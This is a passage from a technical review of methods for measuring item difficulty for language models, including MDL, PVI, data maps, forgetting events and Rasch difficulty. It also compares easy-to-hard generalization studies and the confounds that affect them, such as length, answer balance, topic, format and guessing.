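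$$\text{error rate} \leq \frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For a 1,000-bit rule, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error rate is at most 7%. A task with a longer rule may need more examples, so rule length is a natural measure of difficulty.

The guarantee holds only for new items from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover easy-to-hard generalization. Suppose every easy word problem can be solved by adding up all the numbers in it. Adding every number is then a shorter rule than interpreting the question, and it fits the training data perfectly, but it fails on hard problems that include an irrelevant number. Yang and colleagues prove that shortcuts of this kind can give perfect results on familiar problems and still fail elsewhere. In their experiments, models given all their previous work became unreliable on problems only modestly longer than those in training, while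 models given only the current subproblem stayed accurate on much longer ones.

An easy-to-hard study needs a difficulty score for each item, but the number of bits an item adds to the total depends on its position. Item 3 in the table took 0.32 bits to send after two examples, but it would have taken 1 bit if Alice had sent it first. For this reason, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, consider MDL unsuitable for measuring difficulty. Averaging over several random orders reduces the problem for a whole dataset, but a single item still needs a score that doesn't depend on its position.

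Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring every item after the same amounts of training. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Falcon, Mistral, Persimmon and Llama-1) on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples each. An item's score is the average probability that these 20 trained models give to its correct answer. Items below the 30th percentile were classed as hard, and items above the 70th as easy. The training examples came from 1,000 items held out of the main experiment.

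The score is an average of probabilities, not a number of bits, and this can change the order of items. Here are three invented items, with one model's probability for the correct answer after each amount of training:

| Item | 5 | 20 | 80 | 340 | 900 | Average probability | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
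| C | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.83 |

C is the easiest of the three by average probability but the hardest by average bits, because the logarithm heavily penalises the one confident mistake. Hase and colleagues' method gives A and B the same score, even though the model learns B and makes no progress on A. Researchers who study learning should therefore publish the five values as well as their average.

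The method also fails when the problems are too hard for the models used to measure difficulty. Hase and colleagues left it out when they compared difficulty measures on GSM8K, the hardest dataset for their small models, because the models' loss there was extremely high and the score is meaningful only if the models are reasonably good at the task. When every problem is nearly impossible for a model, differences between the tiny probabilities it assigns to the answers are a poor guide to which problems are harder.

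### How much does the question help?

An encrypted film review contains as much information about the reviewer's opinion as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a language model can use hardly any of it. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore measure difficulty by V-usable information, the information about the label that a given family of models, *V*, can extract from the input.

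To compute it, they train two copies of a model. One learns from questions and labels, while the other gets a blank in place of each question and can learn only how common each label is. They then compare the two on items that neither copy has trained on. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of an item is

$$\text{PVI} = \log_2 p(\text{label} \mid \text{input}) - \log_2 p(\text{label} \mid \text{blank})$$

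If a question has four options, and each option is correct equally often across the dataset, the model without the question gives the correct option a probability of 0.25. If the model with the question gives it 0.5, PVI is log₂(0.5/0.25), or +1 bit. If it gives only 0.05, PVI is log₂(0.05/0.25), or −2.3 bits, which means the question moved the model away from the correct option. The highest possible PVI here is 2 bits. The average PVI over all items estimates the dataset's V-usable information.

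On a balanced test like this, PVI ranks items the same way the trained model's loss does. The loss on the blank input is always 2 bits, so PVI is 2 minus the model's loss in bits. The two rankings differ only when some labels are more common than others, and then PVI can mislead about difficulty. Suppose 90% of the answers in a yes/no dataset are "no". The model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 on two questions, and the correct answers are "no" and "yes". It gets the first right, with a PVI of log₂(0.6/0.9), or −0.6 bits. It gets the second wrong, with a PVI of log₂(0.4/0.1), or +2 bits. Seeing the second question did help the model, raising the probability of "yes" from 10% to 40%, but few people would call that question easier than the first.

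PVI was fairly stable across models in the original tests, at least on data that suited them. Scores from different models correlated above 0.80 on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that CoLA contains less information the models can use, so the estimates are noisier. PVI is therefore least reliable on the tasks that are hardest for the model, much like the score on GSM8K.

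The scores also depend on when training stops. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models for ten passes through SNLI, usable information on test items was lowest at the end, although accuracy had fallen only slightly. The models began assigning lower probabilities to correct answers well before they began to get them wrong.

Researchers still use PVI. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, applies it to comments and the moderators' decisions about them. It splits the data into five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four, so no model scores a comment it was trained on. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts PVI to prompting, which suits large models that are expensive to train.

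### Watching an item during training

Another way to get a score is to train one model on the whole dataset and record what happens to each item along the way. In Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, an item's confidence is the mean probability of its correct label over *E* passes through the data, called epochs. Its variability is the standard deviation of that probability:

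$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(\text{label} \mid \text{input}), \qquad \text{variability} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e - \text{confidence}\right)^2}$$

A "data map" plots one against the other. Items with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those low on both are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous. Three items with two answer options might look like this:

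| Item | Probability after epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Times forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 2 |
| Hard | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Never learned |

Unlike PVI, these numbers come from items the model is training on, so high confidence may mean either that the model has learned a general pattern or that it has memorised the answer.

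The last column follows *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018), which counts a forgetting event each time a model gets an item wrong after getting it right. It ranks items that the model never learns as the hardest. For the image classifiers it studied, counts from different training runs correlated at 0.89 on average, so the measure is quite repeatable.

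Counting forgetting events does not distinguish well between easy items, though. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 92% of the training images were learned and never forgotten in any of five runs, so they all score zero. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, the figure was 31%.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured difficulty using the trained network's internal layers instead. After each layer, they compared the network's representation of an image with those of the training images and took a vote among the labels of the 30 most similar ones. The prediction depth is the first layer from which every vote agrees with the network's final answer. If the votes after layers 0 to 5 are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat and cat, and the final answer is "cat", the prediction depth is 3.

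Images with a low prediction depth were usually learned earlier in training, and the network was more often right about them. An unusual advantage of the measure is that researchers can compute it for a new item without knowing the correct label, because it uses the network's own answer, though they still need a labelled training set. But a low depth only shows that the network reached its answer in an early layer, and the network consistently misclassified some images with low depths. It is also unclear how to apply the measure to a model that writes a long solution, since each token passes through all the layers.

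### Training on easy and hard regions

Swayamdipta and colleagues used their maps for an early version of an easy-to-hard experiment. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of common-sense questions with two options. They tested it on other WinoGrande questions and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an independent test of the same type:

| Training data | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge |
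|---|---|---|
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the lowest confidence | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Third with the highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% |
| All the data | 79.7% | 86.0% |

Easy items made the worst training data, and models trained on the most ambiguous third of items did better on the independent test than models trained on the full dataset. But a model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of those items with easy ones was enough to make training work.

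These results are closer to Hase and colleagues' findings in favor of easy-to-hard training than they seem. An untrained model would score about 50% on WinoGrande. Training on the easiest third of the data raised accuracy 19 points above that baseline, and training on the hardest third raised it 28 points, so easy data gave about 70% of the gain from hard data. That is at the bottom of the range Hase and colleagues usually found for SGR, although the WinoGrande test covered items of all difficulties. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples work well for newer models because they have already learned so much in pretraining.

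The ranking of the thirds doesn't hold for every dataset either. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) ran the same kind of experiment on human-written film reviews with five levels of sentiment and got the opposite result. Models trained on the hardest thirds, by two different measures, scored 30% to 33%, compared with 54% for a random third and 56% to 59% for the easiest thirds. The choice of third made hardly any difference for labelling parts of speech. One possible reason for the poor results on reviews is that the line between, say, "positive" and "very positive" is a matter of taste, so many of the hard reviews may have no clear answer to learn.

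### Learning curves for current language models

There is still no standard way to measure learnability. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) concludes that data difficulty has no generally accepted rigorous definition and lists studies that measure it by training loss, validation loss, the accuracy of 20 models or the length of a model's reasoning.

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured learning curves for 30 whole tasks in areas such as law, medicine and finance. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50 to 5,000 examples of each task and rescaled accuracy so that 0 was the model's zero-shot accuracy and 1 was the best attainable, estimated from human performance or the model's own best result. The area under this curve measures how quickly accuracy rises toward the best attainable as training examples are added. Accuracy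 on some tasks improved with only 50 examples, while on others it hardly changed until the model had many more.

Tasks with similar zero-shot accuracy often had very different learning curves. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a task is hard to learn, because the model may need only a few examples to see what the task requires. Je and Raffel could predict the area under the learning curve moderately well from just 32 labelled examples, with a rank correlation of 0.68, by checking whether the examples the model was least sure about would change its weights in similar directions. However, their measure applies to whole tasks, so it can't rank the items within one dataset by difficulty.

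### What the scores cost and depend on

Measures of learnability don't need human raters, and researchers can compute them for any item with a label. This is useful for datasets without grades, contest results or timings. They differ in how much training they take and whether the model gets to see the item's answer:

| Measure | Sign of a hard item | Does the model train on the item? | Minimum training runs |
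|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues' score | Low average probability | No | 20 |
| PVI | Few or negative bits | No | 2 |
| Data map | Low confidence | Yes | 1 |
| Forgetting events | Many events, or never learned | Yes | 1 |
| Prediction depth | Late layer | Yes or no | 1 |

A single training run is rarely enough to measure how hard an example is to learn. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) reports that scores vary substantially between runs, usually most for the harder examples, and that averaging over runs almost always helps. The labels must also be correct, since a wrong label makes an example look hard to learn.

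Scores still depend on the type of model after averaging over runs. The same study found that only a minority of examples had scores independent of the model, and that scores on as few as eight examples could reveal which type of model had produced them. By contrast, when Lago and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with three other models, including one built from Llama 3.1 8B, items mostly kept their positions on the data map. The positions were less consistent for text written by a language model, some of which was easier for one type of model and harder for another.

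A more basic problem is that pretraining makes these measures harder to interpret. All of an untrained model's improvement comes from the training examples, but a modern language model may have learned the answer already, and the first five examples may only show it how to respond. In the HotpotQA experiments, marking the helpful paragraphs shortened the description less for a pretrained model than for an otherwise identical model trained from scratch. Pretraining had changed how much was left to learn from the same questions.

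Hase and colleagues had too few items in two of their datasets to train the small models, so they used the models' zero-shot confidence instead. They still called this MDL, but it is measured before any training on the task, which makes it a version of the loss measures in the previous section. They also couldn't rule out that their test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining data. If they had, a very hard question whose answer is widely available online could get the same score as a simple sum.

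## Do the measures agree, and does the choice change the findings?

Two of the best-known studies of easy-to-hard generalization reach nearly opposite conclusions. In January 2024, Hase and colleagues reported that easy training data is almost as useful as hard data for solving hard problems. In November 2025, Kordi and colleagues reported that training on easy data helps little on much harder problems. The two studies measured difficulty differently, and the measures disagree, often badly. But they also used different models, training methods and comparisons, which probably matter at least as much as the choice of measure.

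### How closely do the measures agree?

Within each of their four datasets, Hase and colleagues found fairly low correlations between measures such as grade, expert score, length and number of steps. Yet Llama-2-70b was less accurate on harder items by nearly all of these measures, though answer length in MMLU was an exception. The two findings are compatible. If two measures each correlate at 0.3 with what is hard for a model, and have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09.

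Kordi and colleagues compared such measures with Rasch difficulty, fitted to language models' results. Besides ARC, GSM8K and MATH, they used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options, and BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks that earlier models found difficult. Their strongest and most inconsistent results were:

| Measure | Items | Spearman correlation with Rasch difficulty |
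|---|---|---|
| Steps in the solution | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Steps in the solution | MATH, level 5 only | −0.08 |
| Length of the answer | MATH, level 5 only | 0.56 |
| Length of the answer | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |
| Length of the question | BBH | 0.42 |

Most of the other correlations, including those for school grades and expert ratings, were between −0.3 and 0.3. A measure that works on one dataset can therefore fail on another. Problems from a single level of MATH vary less in difficulty than those in the whole dataset, which tends to lower correlations. But this can't fully explain the result for steps, because answer length did well on the same problems.

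Human and model measures agree better when the human scale covers a wide range. *RIDE* (2025) compared contest levels from Art of Problem Solving with language models' accuracy and found a correlation of −0.52, so models did worse at higher levels. The models' error rates and the fitted IRT difficulties agreed with the human levels about equally well. Measures of the same kind can agree much more closely. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), six difficulty scores for photographs, all computed from image classifiers, had high rank correlations with one another.

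The measures sometimes disagree sharply. A third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The question is in the hardest tenth for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. Both models can surely predict that the ball speeds up. The leaderboard scored ARC answers by the probabilities a model assigns to the options, so the wrong answers may be due more to this scoring method than to a weakness in physics.

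Another of the hardest items, a high-school question from MMLU-Pro, asks for the smallest sample that gives a poll a margin of error of 2.5%. The formula gives 1,536.64, which rounds up to 1,537, but 1,536 is also an option. A teacher who rates the question by its topic could easily miss this trap.

### Could unreliable labels explain the low correlations?

Two measures can correlate weakly because they capture different things or because at least one of them is noisy. Psychologists call the effect of noise attenuation. A measure's reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same items, for example by two equally good raters. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

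$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Suppose expert ratings have a reliability of 0.49 and failure rates from a large group of models have a reliability of 1. The square root is 0.7, so even if experts and models agreed perfectly about difficulty, the observed correlation would be only 0.7. An observed correlation of 0.35 would imply a true one of 0.35/0.7, or 0.5. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and only approximate for ranks.)

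When Kordi and colleagues refitted the Rasch difficulties with a random quarter of the models, the new order correlated with the original at 0.998 or more. They clearly had enough models, so noise in the difficulties isn't the problem here. A different kind of model could still produce a different order.

If noise in the human labels alone made a true correlation of 1 appear as 0.3, the labels' reliability would have to be 0.09, which is close to pure noise. Expert ratings are not that unreliable. Noise also can't turn a positive correlation into a negative one, such as the −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro. Most of the disagreement is therefore probably real. Li and colleagues' finding that models make the same mistakes when rating exam questions supports this, since random errors would not be shared.

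Attenuation matters more when the solvers are too similar. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) warns that difficulty estimates become unreliable when simulated examinees vary too little in ability, particularly for easy items that nearly all of them get right.

### Items that are hard for only one group

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when solvers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting it right. Exam boards look for DIF to find unfair questions. For example, a vocabulary question about sailing may be harder for pupils who live far from the sea than for equally able pupils on the coast.

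A difference in overall ability is not DIF. In the Rasch model, a more able group does better on every item, but the gap in difficulty between any two items stays the same. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, provide data that clearly break this rule. They gave people and models confusing sentences, each followed by a simple question. Two of the seven types were:

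| Example | Question | People correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | 30% | 45% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | 32% | 98% |

Taking the logarithm of the odds of success converts each percentage into Rasch units. The two types are about 0.1 units apart for people and about 4.1 units apart for GPT-5, so no single pair of difficulties fits both. A study that pooled people and models would get an average that doesn't fit either group.

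Amouyal and colleagues suggest that nested clauses strain working memory, which models have more of than people, while sentences like the one about the policeman require dropping a first interpretation. The test conditions also differed, since people saw one word at a time, each for less than half a second, and then had five seconds to answer. GPT-5's figures are for low reasoning effort. At high effort, it answered correctly on about 92% of the sentences like the policeman one. DIF can therefore depend on how a model is run as well as on which model it is.

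A single item can also have an extreme difficulty estimate. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), language models answered a questionnaire about computer and phone skills as if they were people. Based on their answers, the difficulty of scanning for malware was 5.6 Rasch units above the average item in one version and 8.7 in another. These distances are three to four times the full range of item difficulty for people.

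An item that is hard only for models belongs in the easy group if researchers want to know whether people could have labelled the training items, and in the hard group if they want to know whether a model can learn to solve what it currently can't.

### Hase and colleagues: seven measures, four datasets

Hase and colleagues used six human measures (grade, expert score, Bloom's skill, question length, answer length and number of steps) and one based on how smaller models learn, which they call MDL. Not every dataset has labels for all seven. For the two lengths and MDL, they counted the easiest 30% of problems as easy and the hardest 30% as hard.

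Their main results come from Llama-2-70b, a 2023 base model not trained to follow instructions, with eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. They computed 95% intervals by resampling both the test items and the five random draws of examples 100,000 times, so the intervals reflect chance variation in the choice of prompt examples as well as in the test items.

| Dataset and measure | SGR on hard items | SGR on all items |
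|---|---|---|
| ARC, grade | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.09 |
| ARC, expert score | 0.98 ± 0.36 | 0.96 ± 0.08 |
| ARC, Bloom's skill | 1.00 ± 0.20 | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| MMLU, high school or college | 0.97 ± 0.59 | 1.00 ± 0.27 |
| StrategyQA, steps | 0.72 ± 0.93 | 0.87 ± 0.32 |
| GSM8K, steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 | 0.98 ± 0.39 |

On hard items, only the ARC grade result is precise. The GSM8K interval, for example, runs from 0.19 to 1.39. Hase and colleagues call the results statistically significant, but the p-values for MMLU and StrategyQA are both 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results on all items are more precise, but they don't isolate performance on hard items, since many of the items are easy. SGR on MMLU was also near 100% for the smaller Llama-2 models (7 and 13 billion parameters).

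Hase and colleagues also tested whether easy data can be a better use of a labeling budget. If hard examples cost twice as much to label, spending the same amount on easy ones led to higher accuracy on hard items more often than not. Easy data also did better on MMLU when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

To study a larger gap in difficulty, they gave the model much easier examples from ARC and tested it on college questions from MMLU. SGR was 97% with high-school examples from MMLU, 74% with eighth-grade examples from ARC, and 57% with third-grade examples from ARC. The drop from 97% to 74% reflects a change of dataset as well as grade, so only the drop from 74% to 57% isolates the effect of grade.

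That second drop is small in accuracy terms. Ten examples raised accuracy on the high-school and college questions together from 48% to 57%. If the gain was similar on the college questions alone, the difference between eighth-grade and third-grade examples was about 1.5 percentage points, or nine of the 603 questions, which could easily be chance. Third-grade science questions still apparently gave more than half the benefit of college ones, which is more surprising than the decline.

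### Kordi and colleagues: ten bins, seven models

For each of six datasets, Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each of their ten bins of Rasch difficulty and tested each copy on the other nine. They did this for seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The results form a grid for each model and dataset. Each row is a training bin, each column is a test bin, and each cell shows how much fine-tuning changed accuracy from the zero-shot baseline. The diagonal cells are blank because their training and test items would be the same.

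The largest gains were mostly on test items close in difficulty to the training items. With Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest bin helped on neighbouring bins, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the scale upwards. Far from the training bin, accuracy sometimes fell below the zero-shot baseline. On BBH, models trained on the hardest bins also got worse at easy questions.

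Not every dataset showed this pattern. On ARC, training on any one bin made almost no difference to performance on the others. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across bins, but the Llama models mostly didn't improve, even though the bins were identical.

Each bin contains about 1,200 questions on MMLU-Pro, but only 117 on ARC and about 76 on MuSR, a set of long stories with questions about them. With 76 questions and accuracy near 50%, a single score has a standard error of nearly six points. Each model was also trained only once per bin, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little. Wrong labels seem to be a lesser concern, at least on GSM8K, where a manual check of the hardest bin found five wrong labels, or less than 4%.

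### Why do they reach different conclusions?

Part of the conflict disappears when one compares the same quantities. Hase and colleagues ask how much of the benefit of hard data easy data provides. To answer this from Kordi and colleagues' grid, one has to pick a column of hard test items and compare the rows for easy and hard training within it. Here is an invented example, with gains in percentage points:

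| Training bin | Gain on bin 1 (easy) | Gain on bin 8 (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 6 | 2 |
| 9 (hardest) | 3 | 2.5 |

Along the top row, the gain from easy data shrinks from 6 points to 2, which looks like poor generalization. In the right-hand column, however, easy data gives 2 of the 2.5 points that hard data gives, so SGR is 80%. Both descriptions are correct. Kordi and colleagues emphasise the change along the rows, but that change also depends on how much room for improvement each test bin offers.

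The ARC results have this problem. If no training bin improves accuracy on any other, there is no gap to recover, and the grid can't show whether easy data is worse than hard data. On MMLU-Pro, however, the gains cluster around the diagonal, so hard items benefit more from hard training than from easy training. The two studies do seem to disagree here.

The difficulty measure could explain some of that. Suppose a human measure correlates at only 0.2 with difficulty for models. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, about 41% of the items in the easiest 30% by the human measure are in the harder half for models. This pushes SGR towards 100%, as random rating errors do.

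Hase and colleagues' results suggest that human labels don't fully explain their optimistic conclusion, because SGR also stayed high when they used MDL, which comes from models rather than people. However, MDL is not Rasch difficulty, and it is based on four small models instead of thousands.

The number of groups also matters, but less than it may seem. On average, the easiest and hardest 30% of items are 70 percentiles apart, while the easiest and hardest of ten bins are 90 apart. Kordi and colleagues note that their finding is consistent with the decline Hase and colleagues saw with larger gaps.

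The most important difference may well be in the models and training methods. A base model has to learn from the examples how to respond at all, and easy examples can teach that as well as hard ones. Kordi and colleagues used models that had already learned how to respond, so the models had less to gain, and the remaining gain may have depended more on the content of the examples.

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights can also harm its performance in ways that prompting can't. On MATH, every model did much worse after training on the dataset's own solutions, so Kordi and colleagues replaced many of them with correct solutions written by Qwen and Llama models. A model may therefore score below its zero-shot baseline because the training data suited it badly, rather than because the data was at the wrong difficulty.

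### Four other studies that seem to conflict

Four more studies often appear in this debate, three of which came up in earlier sections. The fourth, *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), studied whether a model that solves a hard problem also solves an easier version. In one pair, the easy problem is to find the number of bedrooms in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard one is to find the number of windows in those bedrooms if each has two.

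| Study | Source of the difficulty labels | Training | What was measured | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Levels in MATH | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on levels 1–3 or all levels | Accuracy on MATH | Easy supervision can match or beat supervision at all levels |
| Yang and colleagues | Steps in GSM8K solutions | Fine-tuning on mixtures of easy and hard problems | Consistency between easy and hard versions | More hard data mostly improves consistency |
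| Ding and colleagues | Results of contestants or models | Fine-tuning on one of seven groups | Accuracy compared with training on a random mixture | Training helps most at similar difficulty |
| Pikus and colleagues | The model's own success rate | Reinforcement learning on a tenth of the problems | Mainly accuracy on the whole test set | The hardest problems help most |

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues' consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easy version of a problem given that it solves the hard version. A model that solves only 10% of the hard problems can therefore have a perfect score if it also solves the easy versions of that 10%. So the study doesn't show that hard data is better for solving hard problems. Even for consistency, a mixture with 20% easy problems did better than hard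 problems alone.

Sun and colleagues come closest to the question Hase and colleagues asked. They fine-tuned a 34-billion-parameter model on either easy problems or problems of all levels, using two sets of written solutions. With one set, the model scored 24.8% on the test after training on easy problems and 25.6% after training on all levels. With the other set, it scored 32.2% and 35.4%. Changing the source of the solutions widened the gap from 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points, even though the difficulty labels stayed the same.

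Pikus and colleagues' results also depend on more than difficulty. Besides GSM8K, they used a task in which a model has to keep track of objects as people swap them. Qwen3-4B gained about 1 point from training on the easiest tenth of the problems and 14 from the hardest tenth, while Phi-4 gained 30 from the easiest and 33 from the hardest. The task had only 125 training problems, so each tenth contained about 12, and a few unusual problems could have made a large difference.

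### What happens when only the measure changes?

The best way to find out whether the choice of measure matters is to keep everything else fixed, and one part of Hase and colleagues' study nearly does this. When they tested on all ARC items, they used the same dataset, model and prompting method for each measure, so mainly the choice of training examples differed. SGR was 1.00 for grade, 0.96 for expert score and 0.98 for Bloom's skill, with intervals of less than ±0.1, so the choice among these three measures made no detectable difference on ARC. But ARC is a weak test, since the model got 86% right without any examples, and the result covers items of all difficulties.

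Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, compared more measures. They gave models the same 20,000 mathematics problems in different orders, starting with either the easiest or the hardest. Another model estimated the number of steps, the complexity of the notation and how hard each problem was to understand. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model finds a piece of text, came from the answers of the model they were training. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on GSM8K was:

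| Measure used to order the problems | Easiest first | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Complexity of the notation | 65.0% | 64.9% |
| Difficulty of understanding the problem | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| Perplexity of the model's answers | 65.4% | 60.2% |

A random order gave 62.5%. With 512 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so some of the differences could be chance. The pattern across five tests is more convincing. Starting with the hardest problems worked better in four of the tests when Jia and colleagues measured difficulty by steps, but starting with the easiest worked better in all five when they used perplexity. Two researchers who each tried only one of these measures could have drawn opposite conclusions.

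For a measure of the model's confidence, their "reverse" (hard-to-easy) order starts with the problems on which the model is most confident, which most people would call easy.

The choice of measure may matter less with more training. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on 10 billion tokens, sorting the text by each of six difficulty measures. Most easy-first orders sped up early learning, but the final models only matched or slightly outperformed those trained in random order. Sorting by perplexity gave large early gains and then a noticeable drop, possibly because the text with the highest perplexity was often noisy as well as difficult. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (2026), which classifies the methods of 90 works on ordering training data, concludes that researchers still haven't agreed on which difficulty measure to use for a given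 problem.

All of these models were eventually trained on both easy and hard data, so the experiments on ordering don't directly test easy-to-hard generalization. A direct test would use each measure to select an easy training set from the same pool, train the same model on each set, and compare the results on one fixed set of items that are hard by every measure. Because the measures agree so weakly, building that test set would require a large pool. If three unrelated measures each rate 30% of items as hard, only 2.7% of the items are hard by all three.

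## What else differs between an easy set and a hard set?

An easy set and a hard set usually differ in more than difficulty. The hard questions may be longer, cover different subjects or have more mistakes in their answer keys. Statisticians call such differences confounds, because researchers can mistake their effects for effects of difficulty. Confounds can make easy training data look better or worse than it is.

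### Length

Hard questions often have longer answers. Clark and colleagues report that answer options in ARC average 3.7 words in the Easy Set and 4.9 in the harder Challenge Set. But when Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2-70b on MMLU, its accuracy didn't fall as the answers got longer, perhaps because many short answers in mathematics and physics are numbers that have to be calculated.

Differences in solution length mostly make easy training data look worse. A model trained only on short solutions may stop too early on a problem that needs a long one, even if it could manage every step. A token limit that suits easy problems can also cut off solutions to hard ones, however the model was trained. Hase and colleagues avoided this on GSM8K by using the hard problems to choose their 300-token limit.

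One remedy is matching. For each easy item, researchers look for a hard item of about the same length, and they discard items without a partner. Another is regression, which estimates the effects of several differences at once:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{difficulty} + \beta_2 \ln(\text{length}) + \text{subject effect}$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the effect of difficulty among test items of the same length and subject. Regression on test items can't correct an imbalance in the training set, so researchers still have to match the items they train on. Both methods can also remove real differences in difficulty. If a problem is hard because it takes nine steps, those steps also make its solution long, and matching on length may exclude it.

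### Answers

All the answers in StrategyQA are "yes" or "no". Hase and colleagues didn't sort its questions by the number of characters in the answer, because every "no" would have counted as easy and every "yes" as hard. A model trained on the easy set could have learned to always say "no" and scored 0% on the hard set, while a model trained on the hard set could have scored 100% by always saying "yes". With a zero-shot baseline of 62%, SGR would then have been (0 − 62)/(100 − 62), or −163%, regardless of how difficult the questions were.

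Milder imbalances are easier to miss. If 60% of the easy answers are "no" and 60% of the hard ones are "yes", a model that learns to favor the more common answer in its training set will lose some accuracy on the other set. This again makes easy data look worse. Giving both sets the same share of each answer prevents this.

### Topic

College questions in MMLU also cover different material from high-school questions. One computer science question lists assignments such as A := B + C and asks how quickly they can run on as many identical processors as necessary. Few high-school courses cover parallel computing, so a model that fails this question may lack knowledge rather than reasoning ability. Hard training examples are more likely to cover the topics of the hard test, which puts training on easy examples at a disadvantage.

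Using the same fields at both levels, as Hase and colleagues did, helps only partly, because college mathematics includes whole subjects that schools don't teach. *KLEAR* (2026), a project for evaluating language models in Korean, goes further by changing how hard it is to apply a piece of knowledge while keeping the knowledge itself the same. It also sorts models' mistakes by cause. Of 5,808 wrong responses to the original questions, 575 attached the wrong identity or attribute to a law, an event or some other entity. Practice in reasoning would do little to prevent these mistakes, which are failures of knowledge.

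### Format

Easy examples can teach a model the answer format as well as hard ones can. If ten solved examples taught it only the format, SGR would be close to 100%, so learning the format makes easy data look better.

To test this explanation, Hase and colleagues prompted Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7B with trivially simple questions in the same format as the real ones. One was what colour the sky is when it's sunny, with the options grey, blue, black and orange. ChatGPT produced 50 such questions for MMLU and 40 for StrategyQA, and each prompt used ten or eight of them as examples. On the hard test questions, the best set of examples did significantly better than the others in three of four comparisons. If only format mattered, all the sets would have worked equally well, because they all had the same format. Hard StrategyQA examples didn't help Llama-2-70b at all in this test, although their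 format was right.

The control shows that models learn more than format from the examples, but format could still account for most of the gain. Choosing the best set after seeing the results also makes a significant difference easier to find. A stricter study would use accuracy after trivial examples as the baseline. Suppose a model scores 48% on hard questions with no examples, 54% with trivial ones, 56% with easy ones and 57% with hard ones. SGR is 8/9, or 89%, against the usual baseline of no examples, but only 2/3, or 67%, against the trivial examples.

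### Guessing

Multiple-choice questions hide part of the drop in accuracy from easy to hard items. If a model can solve a share *k* of the items and guesses at random among *m* options on the rest, its accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

| Share the model can solve | Written answer | Four options | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

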